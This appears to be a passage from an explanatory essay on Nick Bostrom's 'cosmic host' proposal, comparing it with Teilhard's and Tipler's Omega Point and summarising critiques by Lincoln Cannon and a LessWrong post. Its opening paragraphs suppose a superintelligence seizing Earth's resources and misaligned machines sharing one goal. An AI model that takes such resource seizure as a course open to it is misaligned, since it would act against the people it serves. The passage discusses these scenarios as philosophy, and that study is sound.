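However, the same calculation could favour taking the Earth's resources, because the host might reward machines that used them on its behalf. The result depends on which reward is more likely, and nobody knows. A superintelligence might also conclude that no host can reach it. Bostrom says that selfish reasons should influence any superintelligence that recognises them, but moral reasons might influence only one that already has moral motives. The orthogonality thesis therefore still applies, because it holds that a superintelligence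 need not have such motives.

The host might not want what humans want, either. Bostrom considers it potentially objectionable and unwise to care exclusively about humans and other life on Earth. He also describes a case in which nearly all failures to align AI with human values produce machines with the same goal. If such machines made up most of the host, they might prefer us to fail, because our machine would then share their goal. In other cases the host might prefer us to succeed. Humans are easily satisfied, in that most would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, so a machine with human values might make a good neighbour.

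Bostrom's view slightly resembles the old idea of a duty to hasten the singularity. He suspects the host would dislike delays that make it much more likely that humans will never build a superintelligence. He thinks a worldwide ban meant to last six months might become permanent, whereas if a leading company paused for six months to check its safety measures, its competitors would soon be catching up. But he thinks the host might prefer people to solve the alignment problem first, as long as the delay didn't greatly raise the risk of never building superintelligence.

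The cosmic host differs from both versions of the Omega Point:

| | Teilhard's Omega Point | Tipler's Omega Point | Bostrom's cosmic host |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it exists | Already, outside the process of evolution | At the end of time | Probably already |
| What it is | A personal God who unites minds in love | The single final state of a collapsing universe | One or more powerful beings, who may disagree |
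| Whether history must lead to it | Yes | Yes | No |
| What it offers humans | Union, for those who accept it | Resurrection | Protection, if its rules cover them |

Bostrom's proposal overlaps with Tipler's in one respect. He writes that if we live in a simulation, it might be possible to continue the lives of people who have died in it, though he does not say that anyone will do so.

Some religious readers draw stronger conclusions from the proposal than Bostrom does. *God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024), by the Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon, argues that it is incoherent to trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. Cannon has a point, since if civilisations like ours usually become superhuman, we are probably not the first. But someone could trust in our future because of something unusual about us, or because they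 think intelligent life is extremely rare. And any superhuman beings that already exist need not be good, so their existence alone would not justify anything like trust in God.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), a post on LessWrong, breaks Bostrom's case into a series of assumptions and examines each one. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *What can we say about the cosmic host*, the argument needs better grounds for its assumptions about what superintelligences want, whether aliens expand through space, and whether advanced minds come to think alike. This criticism is fair, and the last assumption is the hardest to support. It requires minds to converge on goals and rules of conduct, but the best arguments for convergence concern only how minds pursue the goals they already have.
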